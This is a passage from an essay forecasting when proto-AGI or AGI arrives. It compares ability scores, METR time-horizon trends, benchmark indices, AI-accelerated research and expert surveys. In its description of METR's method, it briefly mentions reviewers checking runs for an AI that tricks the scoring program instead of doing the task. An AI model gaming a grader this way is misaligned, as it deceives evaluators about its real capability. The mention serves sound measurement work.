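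However, an average is a poor test of whether a system has many basic abilities, since a system with full marks in five abilities and nothing in the other five also averages 50%. A better test might be a low minimum in every ability, say 30%. GPT-5 reached that in nine of the ten, all except memory storage. By this test, the remaining distance as of GPT-5 was the time it would take some system to earn 3 of the 10 points for memory storage. The share-covered formula can't estimate that time, because the lowest score was zero for both models, which makes f zero, and the formula divides by f.

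Legg's 2011 description differs somewhat from both versions. His list included control of movement, which the ten abilities leave out, and did not mention long-term memory. GPT-5 might fall short on his list because it lacks a body, but its zero for long-term memory storage would not count against it.

Fourati proposes a compromise between the average and the minimum. Scores s₁ to sₙ can be combined with the generalised mean

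((1/n) Σ sᵢ^p)^(1/p),

where p controls how far a strength can make up for a weakness. At p = 1 this is the ordinary average. As p approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean, which multiplies the scores together and takes the nth root, and as p falls without limit it becomes the lowest score. Fourati averages the results for all values of p from −1 to 1. Using an earlier total of 58% for GPT-5, he gets 24% for GPT-5 and 7% for GPT-4. A straight line through these figures gains 17 points in 29 months and has 76 to go, which takes it to the middle of 2036. The same two models, scored on the same tasks, thus lead to dates seven years apart.

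Fourati makes a good case that strength in mathematics should not make up for missing memory in a general system, but his 24% is fragile. A single zero makes a geometric mean zero, so he replaces zeros with a tiny positive number before calculating, which gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16%. A number a thousand times larger, still only a tenth of a percent of human level, would have raised that mean to about 31%.

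Fourati also notes that 24% is close to GPT-5 Pro's score of about 18% on ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark of visual puzzles. This is weak support, because percentages on different tests don't necessarily measure the same distance.

Strict measures also tend to jump. Fourati imagines a successor to GPT-5 that differs only in scoring 30% for memory storage. With the current scores, its ordinary average would rise by 3 points, to 60%, but its geometric mean would jump to about 54%. A straight line through the earlier geometric means would have put that result years away. The geometric mean is useful for finding the ability that most limits a system, but extending its past trend is a bad way to predict when developers will fix that ability.

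### Weights and human tests

In *From Checklists to Clusters*, Reynolds (2025) objects to giving every ability the same weight. He notes that a system that scores 90% for speed and zero for memory storage gets 9 points from those two abilities, and a system that scores 90% for knowledge and zero for speed also gets 9 points from its two. He thinks these failures are not equivalent, because a system that cannot retain anything new lacks something essential to general intelligence.

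Hendrycks and colleagues largely concede this. They chose equal weights to reward breadth, but they accept that other weights could be reasonable. They also warn that a system with no memory storage could total 90% and still be badly impaired, so they recommend publishing all ten scores along with the total.

The forecast date depends less on the weights than on how the scores are combined. Doubling the weight of memory storage moves the straight-line date from early 2029 to November 2029, while dropping speed instead moves it to July 2028. Changing how the scores are combined moves the date by seven years.

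A deeper objection is that psychologists designed these tests for people. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) grants that standard procedures allow different graders to repeat a test, but argues that repeatability does not show that the test measures the same thing in a machine as in a person. People who are strong in one broad ability tend to be strong in the others, so a short test can indicate many abilities it does not cover. GPT-5 has full marks in mathematics and none in memory storage, a combination that would suggest a brain injury in a person. Its mathematics score is therefore a poor guide to its other abilities.

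Hendrycks and colleagues define each ability by its tasks, and usually treat a high score on a particular dataset as necessary but not sufficient. They also suggest rewording questions to catch models that have memorised the answers. These precautions address memorisation reasonably well, but they do not show that a model with a perfect score could handle tasks outside the list. Todd suspects that 100% would still fall short of AGI, because some of the missing abilities will be hard to benchmark. If he is right, the 2029 date is too early for AGI even if the straight-line trend holds. This is less of a problem for a proto-AGI forecast, because the target is lower.

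### How hard the last points are

A straight line treats every point as equally hard to gain. Khoja and Hiscott instead sort the missing abilities by the kind of advance each needs. The easiest kind is ordinary research and engineering, the next is a "standard breakthrough" such as OpenAI's first reasoning models in 2024, and the hardest is a change as large as the arrival of pretrained transformers. They expect ordinary work to supply everything except memory storage, for which they think one standard breakthrough would probably be enough.

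Khoja and Hiscott's evidence is stronger for some abilities than for others. On part of SPACE, a spatial reasoning benchmark, OpenAI's models improved from 43.8% in May 2024 to 70.8% in August 2025, against a human average of 88.9%. GPT-5 did worse than most people on a picture-based IQ test, but the best models scored 15 to 40 points higher when given the same puzzles as text, which suggests that they had more trouble interpreting the pictures than reasoning. Khoja and Hiscott also note that GPT-5 made up false answers to more than 30% of the questions on one test, while Anthropic's models did so far less often, so other companies can probably reduce this problem too.

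Khoja and Hiscott have less evidence about intuitive physics. On IntPhys 2, a benchmark that asks whether the events in a video are physically possible, the best models did only slightly better than chance. Khoja and Hiscott would not be surprised if ordinary work improved this, because general progress tends to raise many abilities at once. That may well happen, but they are hoping for it rather than extrapolating from a trend in existing models.

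A newer model has probably earned at least one of the points GPT-5 missed. ARC Prize found that GPT-6 Astra invented its own algebraic notation to keep track of objects, rules and unfinished plans in games it had never seen. That ability would very likely earn it the point for adaptation.

Memory storage is harder to judge. *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, a September 2026 assessment by the consultancy Forrester, says that Astra learns during a session but that the learning "dies with the run". An agent could still use saved notes to recall an address from yesterday or a grocery list from last week, which are among the tasks for this ability. Hendrycks and colleagues regard long context windows and search tools as workarounds that hide the lack of a real memory. They think a component that keeps adjusting the model's weights as it gains experience might solve the problem.

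They accept that graders may reach different totals, and their scoring rules leave room for disagreement here. A lenient grader might give an agent with notes most of the 10 points, while a strict one might give it none. At the straight-line pace, gaining 10 points takes nearly ten months. The grader's decision matters more for a proto-AGI that needs 30% in every ability, because GPT-5 already met that minimum in the other nine. A lenient grader could decide that the distance is already zero or negative, but a strict one would still require models that retain what they learn.

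## Extrapolating measured trends to a date

A trend is a better basis for a date when it comes from measuring the same quantity in the same way on many models over several years, rather than on only two. The best-known quantity of this kind is the time horizon, which METR, a research non-profit, introduced in March 2025. An AI's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person.

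### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) describes the method. Most of the tasks are in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and a program scores each result. The easiest tasks only require looking up a fact, and harder ones include training a program to classify data.

METR first times skilled professionals on each task. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, they have an average of about five years' experience. They get the same instructions as the AI and work as fast as they can. METR takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, which limits the effect of one very slow person. If one person succeeds in one hour and another in four, the task counts as a two-hour task.

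METR then runs the AI six times on each task. Reviewers check suspicious runs, in case the AI tricked the scoring program instead of doing the work.

The next step is to fit a curve that relates success to task length. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, give the equation METR originally used. If p is the chance that the AI completes a task that takes a person t hours, then

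ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t.

Here α reflects how capable the AI is, and β how quickly its success rate falls as tasks get longer. A computer finds the values of α and β that best match the AI's successes and failures. At p = 50% the left side is zero, so the 50% time horizon is t = 2^(α/β). For the 80% horizon, the left side is ln 4, or about 1.39.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* found that 80% horizons were roughly five times shorter than 50% horizons, which implies a β of about 0.6. At that β, an AI with a 50% horizon of 16 hours would complete 80% of tasks that take a person about 3 hours, 36% of 32-hour tasks and 12% of tasks that take a full working month. The 50% horizon is therefore the midpoint of a gradual decline in success rate, and an AI completes some tasks well beyond it.

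The horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks an AI can complete, though people often take it to be the time an AI can work on its own. AIs typically finish their successful tasks several times faster than people do. The chance of success also varies among tasks of the same length, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean a 50% chance on every two-hour task. METR found that GPT-5, with a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes at the time, always completed about a third of the tasks of roughly that length, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

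### From seven months to 3.6

In March 2025 the best models, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a horizon of around 50 minutes. Horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In August, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at about 135 days for 2025, compared with 185 for 2024 and 210 over the longer period.

In January 2026, METR increased the number of tasks it uses from 170 to 228, more than doubled the number that take a person at least eight hours, and re-estimated the horizons of 14 models. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* compares the doubling times, with 95% ranges in brackets where METR gave them.

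| Models released | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | 196 days (162 to 223) | 196 days |
| From 2023 | 165 days (129 to 211) | 131 days (107 to 161) |
| From 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The long-run figure did not change, partly because METR kept its old estimates for models from before 2023. METR describes 196 days as seven months, though it is closer to six and a half. For models since 2023, some of the faster growth came from the new tasks, which lowered the horizons of two GPT-4 versions by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%. But the doubling time also gets shorter down the column for the old tasks, so the new tasks can't fully explain the faster growth.

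In METR's next update, published on 20 November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*) put the doubling time at roughly 3.6 months. At that rate the horizon grows tenfold each year, compared with 3.3-fold at a seven-month doubling time. The January figures had already suggested a similar rate. On the new tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of 60 minutes and Claude Opus 4.5, released nine months later, had one of 320 minutes, which is 2.4 doublings, or one every 3.7 months.

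The November update added much longer tasks and some that call for judgment. In one, models designed new tests of AI ability, and METR's researchers rated the tests. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of coverage in MIT Technology Review, states that METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed tests useful. It also quotes METR's rating of newer models such as Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. These statements are hard to reconcile. METR's own rating is the better guide, so the best tests were probably close to useful.

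Judgment therefore seems to be improving, but nobody has a doubling time for it. Matt Putz, one of Kinniment's co-authors, expects that trends on hard-to-check work will remain difficult to establish. A forecast based on the 3.6-month figure covers only work that a program can grade.

### Turning a horizon into a date

If the horizon keeps doubling at a constant rate, the wait for a longer one is

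months = doubling time × log₂(target horizon ÷ present horizon).

The number of doublings still needed is the base-2 logarithm of the target horizon divided by the current one. If the horizon was 16 hours in May 2026, when METR warned that its tasks could not reliably measure longer horizons, and the target is a working month of 167 hours, the horizon must grow by a factor of 10.4, or 3.4 doublings. At 3.6 months per doubling, this would take about 12 months, until May 2027. At seven months per doubling, it would take about 24 months, until May 2028.

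The extrapolated date can depend as much on the current horizon as on the doubling time. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) concedes that her January forecast was too low and reports a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, with a 95% range of 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of that range is 3.6 doublings above the bottom, so the uncertainty about this one model equals 13 months of progress at the November pace.

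If the 12-hour estimate doubles every 3.6 months, the horizon would reach about 80 hours in December 2026. It would reach a working month one doubling later, around the end of March 2027.

None of these dates is for a proto-AGI, because nobody has said what time horizon a proto-AGI needs. The systems that people have already counted as proto-AGIs give some idea. Morris and colleagues thought the leading language models of 2023 had reached Emerging AGI, and GPT-4, the strongest of that year, had a horizon of about four minutes. When Google DeepMind released Gemini Robotics in March 2025, the longest horizons were about an hour. If either horizon is enough, a proto-AGI already exists and no extrapolation is needed. The trend is more useful for a stronger target, such as an AI that can do a month of skilled work unaided, which is about four months away on tasks like METR's.

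### One scale for many benchmarks

Software tasks are a narrow sample of what a proto-AGI should be able to do. METR has found similar exponential trends in other fields, but with very different time horizons, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. A system might have a horizon of days in programming and minutes in another field.

Ho and colleagues proposed a broader measure in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025). Most benchmarks are useful for only a few years, because early models score near zero and later ones near 100%. Ho and colleagues' solution is to put models and benchmarks on the same scale. Each model m has a capability C, each benchmark b has a difficulty D and a steepness k, and the model's expected score is

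1 / (1 + e^(−k(C − D))).

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. A computer searches for the capabilities and difficulties that best fit all the published scores at once. Suppose an old model and a middling one were tested on an easy benchmark, and the middling model and a new one were tested on a hard benchmark. The old and new models can be compared through the middling one, even though they were never tested on the same benchmark.

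Epoch AI uses this method for its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single scale. To estimate when models will reach a target score, a forecaster divides the gap between the target and the best current score by the number of points the best score rises each year. If the gap were 10 points and the best score rose by 15 points a year, models would reach the target in eight months.

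The index suits a broad target better, because strength in coding alone can't raise it as far. Progress on the index became about twice as fast in early 2024, around when time horizons began to double more quickly, so the faster trend is probably not peculiar to METR's tasks.

As Nguyen and Fithian point out, the index's units are hard to interpret. Most people have some idea of what a month of work is, but not of what 170 points is. The index has no natural threshold for a proto-AGI, so a forecaster would have to choose one, perhaps the score of a system that most judges accept as an example. As with an average of scores by cognitive ability, a high total can also hide a missing ability. Movement control, for example, which Legg included in 2011, hardly features in the benchmarks that language-model developers report.

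Some forecasters also use the index to estimate horizons too long for METR's older tasks to measure. They compare index scores and horizons for models that have both, then extend the relationship to newer models. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses this method to estimate a horizon of 26.7 hours at 80% success for the best models of 1 September 2026. If the 50% horizon is still about five times longer, it was around 134 hours on that date and, at the November pace, passed a working month in early October. By this estimate, the working-month target is at the present or slightly in the past, instead of four months away. The conversion is unreliable at horizons this long, but this is the more recent of the two figures.

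### How two assumptions move a forecast

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, uses METR's trend to predict when AI will automate coding. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) defines an Automated Coder as an AI whose owner would rather lay off all the company's human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

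Automating coding is a different target from a proto-AGI. A system could do it without being able to hear or control a robot arm, and a proto-AGI could do many things at a basic level while writing poor code. But the group publishes its assumptions, so readers can see from its revisions how much each one matters.

In April 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid 2028. He had shortened his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He had also lowered his estimate of the 80% time horizon an Automated Coder would need, from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 impressed him. His colleague Eli Lifland shortened his estimate of the doubling time to 4.5 months, and his median moved from early 2032 to mid 2030.

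The doubling formula can separate Kokotajlo's two changes. The calculation assumes that Opus 4.6 had an 80% horizon of 2.4 hours in February 2026, a fifth of its 50% horizon, and that a working year has about 2,000 hours.

| Doubling time | 80% horizon required | Wait from February 2026 | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.5 months | 3 working years | 62 months | April 2031 |
| 5.5 months | 1 working year | 53 months | July 2030 |
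| 4 months | 3 working years | 45 months | November 2029 |
| 4 months | 1 working year | 39 months | May 2029 |

The faster doubling saves 17 months by itself, and the lower requirement saves another six. The lower requirement saves less because cutting it to a third removes only 1.6 of the more than 11 doublings. The requirement is also much harder to justify with data than the doubling time, which METR can measure. Kokotajlo had to judge how long a horizon would let a company do without its engineers.

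All four dates are later than the ones Kokotajlo published at the corresponding stage. His group's model also allows for AI speeding up AI research, which a constant doubling time leaves out.

### Saturated tasks and guessed times

To find the task length at which an AI succeeds half the time, METR needs tasks that the AI fails as well as tasks it completes. Opus 4.6 solved some of METR's hardest tasks, which made it difficult to put an upper limit on the model's ability, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. The newsletter quotes METR's David Rein: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it". If a model succeeds at almost everything, a curve that crosses 50% at 20 hours may fit its results nearly as well as one that crosses at 60 hours.

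The human times are also least reliable for the longest tasks. Nguyen and Fithian report that METR used an expert's estimate instead of timed attempts for 29% of its 228 tasks. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more. So in January 2026, when the best models' time horizons were about to pass eight hours, METR was relying mostly on estimated human times for tasks of that length.

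Errors in the human times affect the trend less than they affect any single horizon. If every human time were double its true value, every horizon would be doubled too, but the doubling time would not change. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data with the uncertainty in human times included, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. However, a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. That is 1.2 doublings, or a little over four months at the November pace.

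ErnestScribbler could not test one bias that might affect the doubling time. METR may have had stronger people attempt the harder tasks. If so, the times recorded for those tasks would be shorter than a typical professional's, and horizons would be growing faster than METR reports.

Doubling the task length may also require different amounts of improvement at different lengths. Nguyen and Fithian used the results of 26 models to estimate how difficult each task is for AI, and compared this with how long the task takes people. Difficulty rose steadily with length, except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where it hardly rose. So going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for an AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although the formula treats them as equal.

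The leading models went through that easy stretch in 2023 and 2024, so trends that include those years make progress look faster than it was. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.5 were both past that stretch, with horizons longer than 30 minutes, and the horizon still doubled every 3.7 months between them. The bigger worry is that another easy stretch, or a hard one, could lie beyond 16 hours, and few tasks of that length have been around long enough to show it.

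### The gap between benchmarks and real work

METR's original tasks are tidier than most jobs because they come with complete instructions, need no knowledge of a particular company, and have answers that a program can mark. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* found that models did much worse on "messier" tasks. In later work, METR found that AI performance dropped substantially when it judged the work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically. METR also advises treating a two-hour task as one that would take a new employee or a freelancer two hours, since someone who knows the project would be quicker.

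In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI estimated that in October its agents completed, unaided, 46% of the real research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours. They completed 79% of jobs monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those writing code that serves models to users. The 46% success rate suggests a 50% horizon of about two and a half hours, whereas METR's trend implies one from about 60 hours to more than 150.

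Naam concludes that the well-known charts badly overstate what AI can do. He compares the 80% horizons predicted from models' index scores with OpenAI's and Google's data on their own employees' tasks. The predicted horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's.

A 33-fold gap is about five doublings. If horizons on real work also double every 3.6 months, they are 18 months behind those on the benchmarks. A forecast of May 2027 for a working month on METR's tasks would then become November 2028 for a month of real research. If horizons on real work grow more slowly, as Naam thinks they do, the delay is longer and keeps growing. He reports that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied.

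OpenAI's success rates, by contrast, are hard to reconcile with a general slowdown. For two-to-four-hour tasks, they rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. On a success curve with METR's usual steepness, that is about 1.8 doublings in seven months, or one every four months, which is close to METR's pace. This is only a rough check, because employees may have handed over different tasks in October than in March, perhaps harder ones as they came to trust the agents. The agents may be quickly learning to do tasks they used to fail while becoming dependable only slowly.

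The size of the gap is uncertain as well. The benchmark side of Naam's comparison is estimated from index scores, not measured directly. Some of the real tasks may also be impossible, an objection that Naam discusses. METR takes its human times from successful attempts, but a researcher can ask an agent for something that nobody could do. If 15% of the tasks are impossible, an agent must complete 94% of the possible ones to complete 80% of all tasks. On the usual curve, this makes the 80% horizon about five times shorter, but the 50% horizon only about 1.5 times shorter. Correcting for the impossible tasks would reduce a 33-fold gap to between six- and sevenfold, and the delay from 18 months to about 10.

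There is still clearly a gap, because OpenAI's figures and METR's work on messy tasks and scoring all agree on the direction. A delay of 10 to 18 months seems reasonable for a forecast about research work. OpenAI's data lead to much the same date without any benchmark. Going from two and a half hours in October 2026 to a working month takes six doublings, or 22 months, which gives August 2028.

The correction matters less for a proto-AGI, because a system with basic abilities that solves simple problems doesn't need to do several hours of research at a leading AI company.

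### If AI speeds up AI research

Everything so far assumes a constant doubling time. AI systems now help improve AI, so the pace of progress could keep rising.

The strongest evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which Anthropic gave METR access to internal data and staff. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. The published case relies mainly on an internal version of the Epoch index. Accounts of the baseline differ. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, compares the year from October 2025 with the previous twelve months, while Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives a baseline of March 2024 to October 2025.

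METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. Outsiders cannot check this properly, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Mowshowitz reports that METR also saw no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration, but Anthropic removed the analysis behind that conclusion too.

Doubling the overall pace of progress would require researchers to work much more than twice as fast. Cotra reasons that a model's ability depends on both computing power and better algorithms. If computing power grows at its old rate, algorithms must improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Algorithmic progress depends on researchers' labour and on computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, progress grows with the square root of labour, so a two- to threefold gain needs four to nine times as much labour.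 New ideas also get harder to find, so her rough estimate is about tenfold. Anthropic's staff informally reported a speed-up of about twelvefold. The match is encouraging, but people are poor judges of how long their work would have taken without a tool, and Cotra calls her own figure very uncertain.

The AI Futures Project changed its forecasts within days. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) write in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that METR's estimates imply AI-driven acceleration is five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. They all now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. The term means roughly an AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. Kokotajlo, who expects the fastest progress, had previously given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. A Superhuman AI Researcher is harder to achieve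 than an Automated Coder, so the revision is larger than the dates alone suggest.

The doubling formula needs only a small change to allow for acceleration. If the next doubling takes d months and each one after it takes a fraction r of the time of the last, then n doublings take

d (1 − rⁿ) / (1 − r)

months. The table starts from 16 hours in May 2026, with d = 3.6 months, and compares a steady pace with one where each doubling is 10% shorter than the last (r = 0.9). The 10% is only an illustration.

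| Target at 50% success | Doublings | Steady pace | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working month on METR's tasks | 3.4 | 12 months | 11 months |
| Working year on METR's tasks | 7.0 | 25 months | 19 months |
| Working month of real research, with a 33-fold gap | 8.4 | 30 months | 21 months |

Acceleration makes a large difference to the forecast date only if the target is distant. With acceleration, the gap between benchmarks and real work adds about 10 months instead of 18, because the extra doublings come last, when they are quickest. The assumption becomes absurd if extended indefinitely, because infinitely many doublings would take only d / (1 − r), or 36 months, and the horizon would become infinite in May 2029.

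The 3.6-month figure probably already includes some of the doubling of pace that METR found at Anthropic, because METR has measured the horizons of some models that benefited from the faster research. Halving the figure to account for that doubling would therefore be a mistake, and only further acceleration would shorten it. Unreleased models are a partial exception. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic's public models alone could look like a single jump followed by a return to the old pace, and that the acceleration is clear only when its internal models are included. If so, public trends will show the acceleration some months late.

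## Forecasts by experts and crowds, and how they have scored

Most published dates for advanced AI come from asking people rather than from extending a measured trend. People can weigh things that nobody has measured, such as how long it will take to invent a missing ability. But their answers depend on which milestone the question names, and the milestones in the large surveys are all much harder to reach than a proto-AGI.

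### Surveys of AI researchers

*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports a 2012–2013 survey of experts. The median answers were a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2040–2050 and a 90% chance by 2075.

AI Impacts has surveyed published AI researchers four times, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to its *FAQ* on survey methods. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, describes the 2023 survey, which 2,778 researchers answered. Some estimated when unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and a smaller number estimated when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply. Both questions concerned feasibility rather than adoption and excluded roles such as jury service, where being human is itself an advantage.

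| Survey | 50% chance for every task | 50% chance for every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

The forecast date for machines mastering every task moved by one year between 2016 and 2022, then by 13 years between the summer of 2022 and October 2023. OpenAI released ChatGPT during that second period, so respondents had reason to revise their forecasts. Still, a forecast that can move by 13 years in little more than a year was probably a loose guess to begin with. In all three surveys, respondents who took their first degree in Asia also expected machines to master every task significantly sooner than those who took theirs in North America. That difference is hard to explain if the answers came mainly from technical knowledge.

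### How wording moves the date

In 2023 the forecast dates for machines doing every task and every occupation were 69 years apart. An occupation is little more than a collection of tasks, so machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people could presumably do every job too, or nearly every job. Grace and colleagues do not know what explains the gap. They point out that only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. People asked about occupations first considered truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, then named a job they thought would be among the last to be automated. Thinking of an especially difficult job may have made them more cautious when they forecast the date for all occupations.

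The form of the question affected the forecasts even when the target was the same. Half the respondents received probabilities of 10%, 50% and 90% and estimated how many years it would take to reach each one. The other half received periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years, and estimated the probability for each. For machines that can do every task, the forecast reached 50% at 17 years with the first form and at 34 years with the second. The published date of 2047 combines the two.

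To turn the answers into one date, Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve, a gamma distribution, to each person's three answers and then averaged the curves. Adamczewski (2024) notes in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines* that both steps require judgement. For example, someone might give the automation of every occupation a 30% chance within 50 years and not be asked about a longer period. They never name a date when it becomes likely, so that date has to come from the fitted curve. The 2116 date, 93 years after the survey, must depend heavily on such curves.

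Grace and colleagues also asked respondents how far their own area had progressed toward human-level performance, as a share of the whole distance, since they started working in it. The median answer implies that, at a steady pace, the area would reach human level in 19 years. In a single month, different questions to members of the same large group produced waits of 17, 19, 34 and 93 years.

### The LEAP panel

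The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports more recent dates from LEAP, the panel of experts and superforecasters, whose eighth round ran in April and May 2026. Under LEAP's strict definition, an AGI must be on sale and must outperform a top-10% professional on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation.

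The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, more than half the panel will agree that such a system exists. If that happens, the median year is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

The 2050 date leaves out the 20% chance that the panel never agrees this century. For the overall probability to reach 50%, the probability conditional on the panel agreeing this century must be 0.5/0.8, or 62.5%. That is halfway between the experts' figures for 2050 and 2065, so their overall median is around 2057. This estimate is approximate because it combines medians from separate questions.

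Waiting for the panel to agree could also add years, even with a strict definition, because its experts often disagree. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that about half the variation in experts' forecasts came from disagreement between them, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty.

### Why these are not dates for a proto-AGI

The targets in the surveys are machines that beat people at every task, or outperform most professionals in every desk job, and both are far beyond a proto-AGI. By Legg's 2011 description, AI has already passed the proto-AGI stage, but it could still be 20 or 30 years from the survey targets.

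Subtracting a few years from a survey's date for human-level AI doesn't give a good forecast for proto-AGI. In 2011 Legg expected a proto-AGI by 2019 and gave human-level AI a 50% chance by 2028, nine years later. Subtracting the same nine years from the surveyed researchers' date of 2047 would put a proto-AGI in 2038, more than a decade after the first systems that arguably qualify.

The AI Impacts surveys include some milestones closer to a proto-AGI. Their 39 tasks include playing a random new computer game at novice level, recognising an object after seeing it once, reading text aloud and folding laundry. Researchers estimated when each task would become feasible, meaning that one of the best-resourced laboratories could get AI to do it in less than a year if it chose to. In 2023 they gave all but six of the tasks at least a 50% chance of being feasible within ten years.

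These answers were also steadier. For the 32 tasks in both the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the average date moved only one year earlier. But a single system with all these abilities could arrive later than the forecasts for each one, just as separate systems could do Gato's tasks before Gato combined them.

### A forecast that ignores what AI can do

All these forecasters had some idea of what AI could already do. In a 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, Tom Davidson asked what someone without that knowledge should believe. He imagined a person isolated since 1956, when AI research began, who learnt each year only how much labour and computing power had gone into the field and that nobody had built AGI. He defined AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost.

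Davidson started from a rule by the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. It treats each year as a trial with the same unknown chance of success. After N failures and no successes, the chance of success in the next trial is 1/(N + 2). For AGI this is absurdly optimistic at the start, because it gives a 50% chance in the first year and 91% within ten years. Davidson replaced the 2 with a number m:

P(success next year) = 1/(N + m).

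The chance of reaching the goal in the first year is then 1/m, and a forecaster can choose m to reflect how hard the goal seemed at the start. Davidson called the result a "semi-informative prior", a starting probability that uses a little outside knowledge.

Take a first-year chance of 1 in 300. There were 64 years without success from 1957 to 2020, so the chance for 2021 is 1/364. If 2021 also fails, the chance for 2022 is 1/365, and so on down to 1/379 for 2036. The chance that all 16 years fail is

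363/364 × 364/365 × … × 378/379 = 363/379 ≈ 0.958.

Everything cancels except the first numerator and the last denominator. The chance of AGI by the end of 2036 is the remaining 4.2%. A first-year chance of 1 in 100 gives 9% for the same period, 1 in 1,000 gives 1.5%, and Laplace's original rule gives 20%.

The answer therefore depends mostly on the first-year chance, which Davidson estimated from history. Scientists have sometimes achieved very ambitious goals within a few decades. In 1930 they did not know about the strong nuclear force, and by 1951 there was a nuclear power plant. He thought this justified giving AGI at least a 5% chance in its first 50 years, which requires a first-year chance of about 1 in 1,000. But he counted only two developments that had transformed work and society as much as AGI would, the Neolithic and Industrial Revolutions, so he went no higher than 1 in 100.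 He settled on about 1 in 300 and stressed that others could reasonably choose differently.

Davidson's own central figure was 8% by 2036, with a range of 1% to 18%. This is higher than 4% because AI was growing faster than a typical research field. He assumed that the number of researchers in a typical field grows by 4% a year and counted each 4% of growth as one trial. The number of AI researchers was growing by about 11% a year, or 2.75 trials a year. If that rate had held since 1956, 176 trials would have failed by 2020 and another 44 would follow by 2036. The chance that one of the 44 succeeds is 44/(176 + 300 + 43), or 8.5%, close to his 8% for this version. Counting computing power instead of researchers raised the chance to 15%. His central figure is a weighted average of the different versions, with some weight on AGI being impossible.

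As Davidson acknowledges, the method ignores how close AI is to AGI and how fast it is improving. If nobody has built his kind of AGI by the end of 2026, the 1-in-300 calculation will then include 70 failures, and the chance of AGI in the following ten years, by 2036, will be 10/379, or 2.6%. From 2020 to 2026, language models went from GPT-3 to proving research-level theorems, but the method counts that period only as six more failures. Davidson intended the result as a starting point for forecasters to adjust using evidence about progress.

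The adjustment would have been large for a proto-AGI. At the end of 2011, after 55 failed years, a forecaster who used this method with a first-year chance of 1 in 100 would have put the chance of a proto-AGI within the next eight years at 8/(55 + 100 + 7), or about 5%, and the chance of one by 2165 at 50%. Legg, who looked at computing power and learning algorithms, was only a few years off. His success is a good reason not to rely on a forecast that leaves out visible progress, though one success doesn't prove that his method was sound.

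### Sixty years of published predictions

*How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) examined 257 predictions about AI made since 1950. Of these, 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each to a single year, taking the middle of a range or the year to which the predictor gave a 50% chance. A few of the 95 were about AI slightly below or well above human level, and he left their dates unadjusted.

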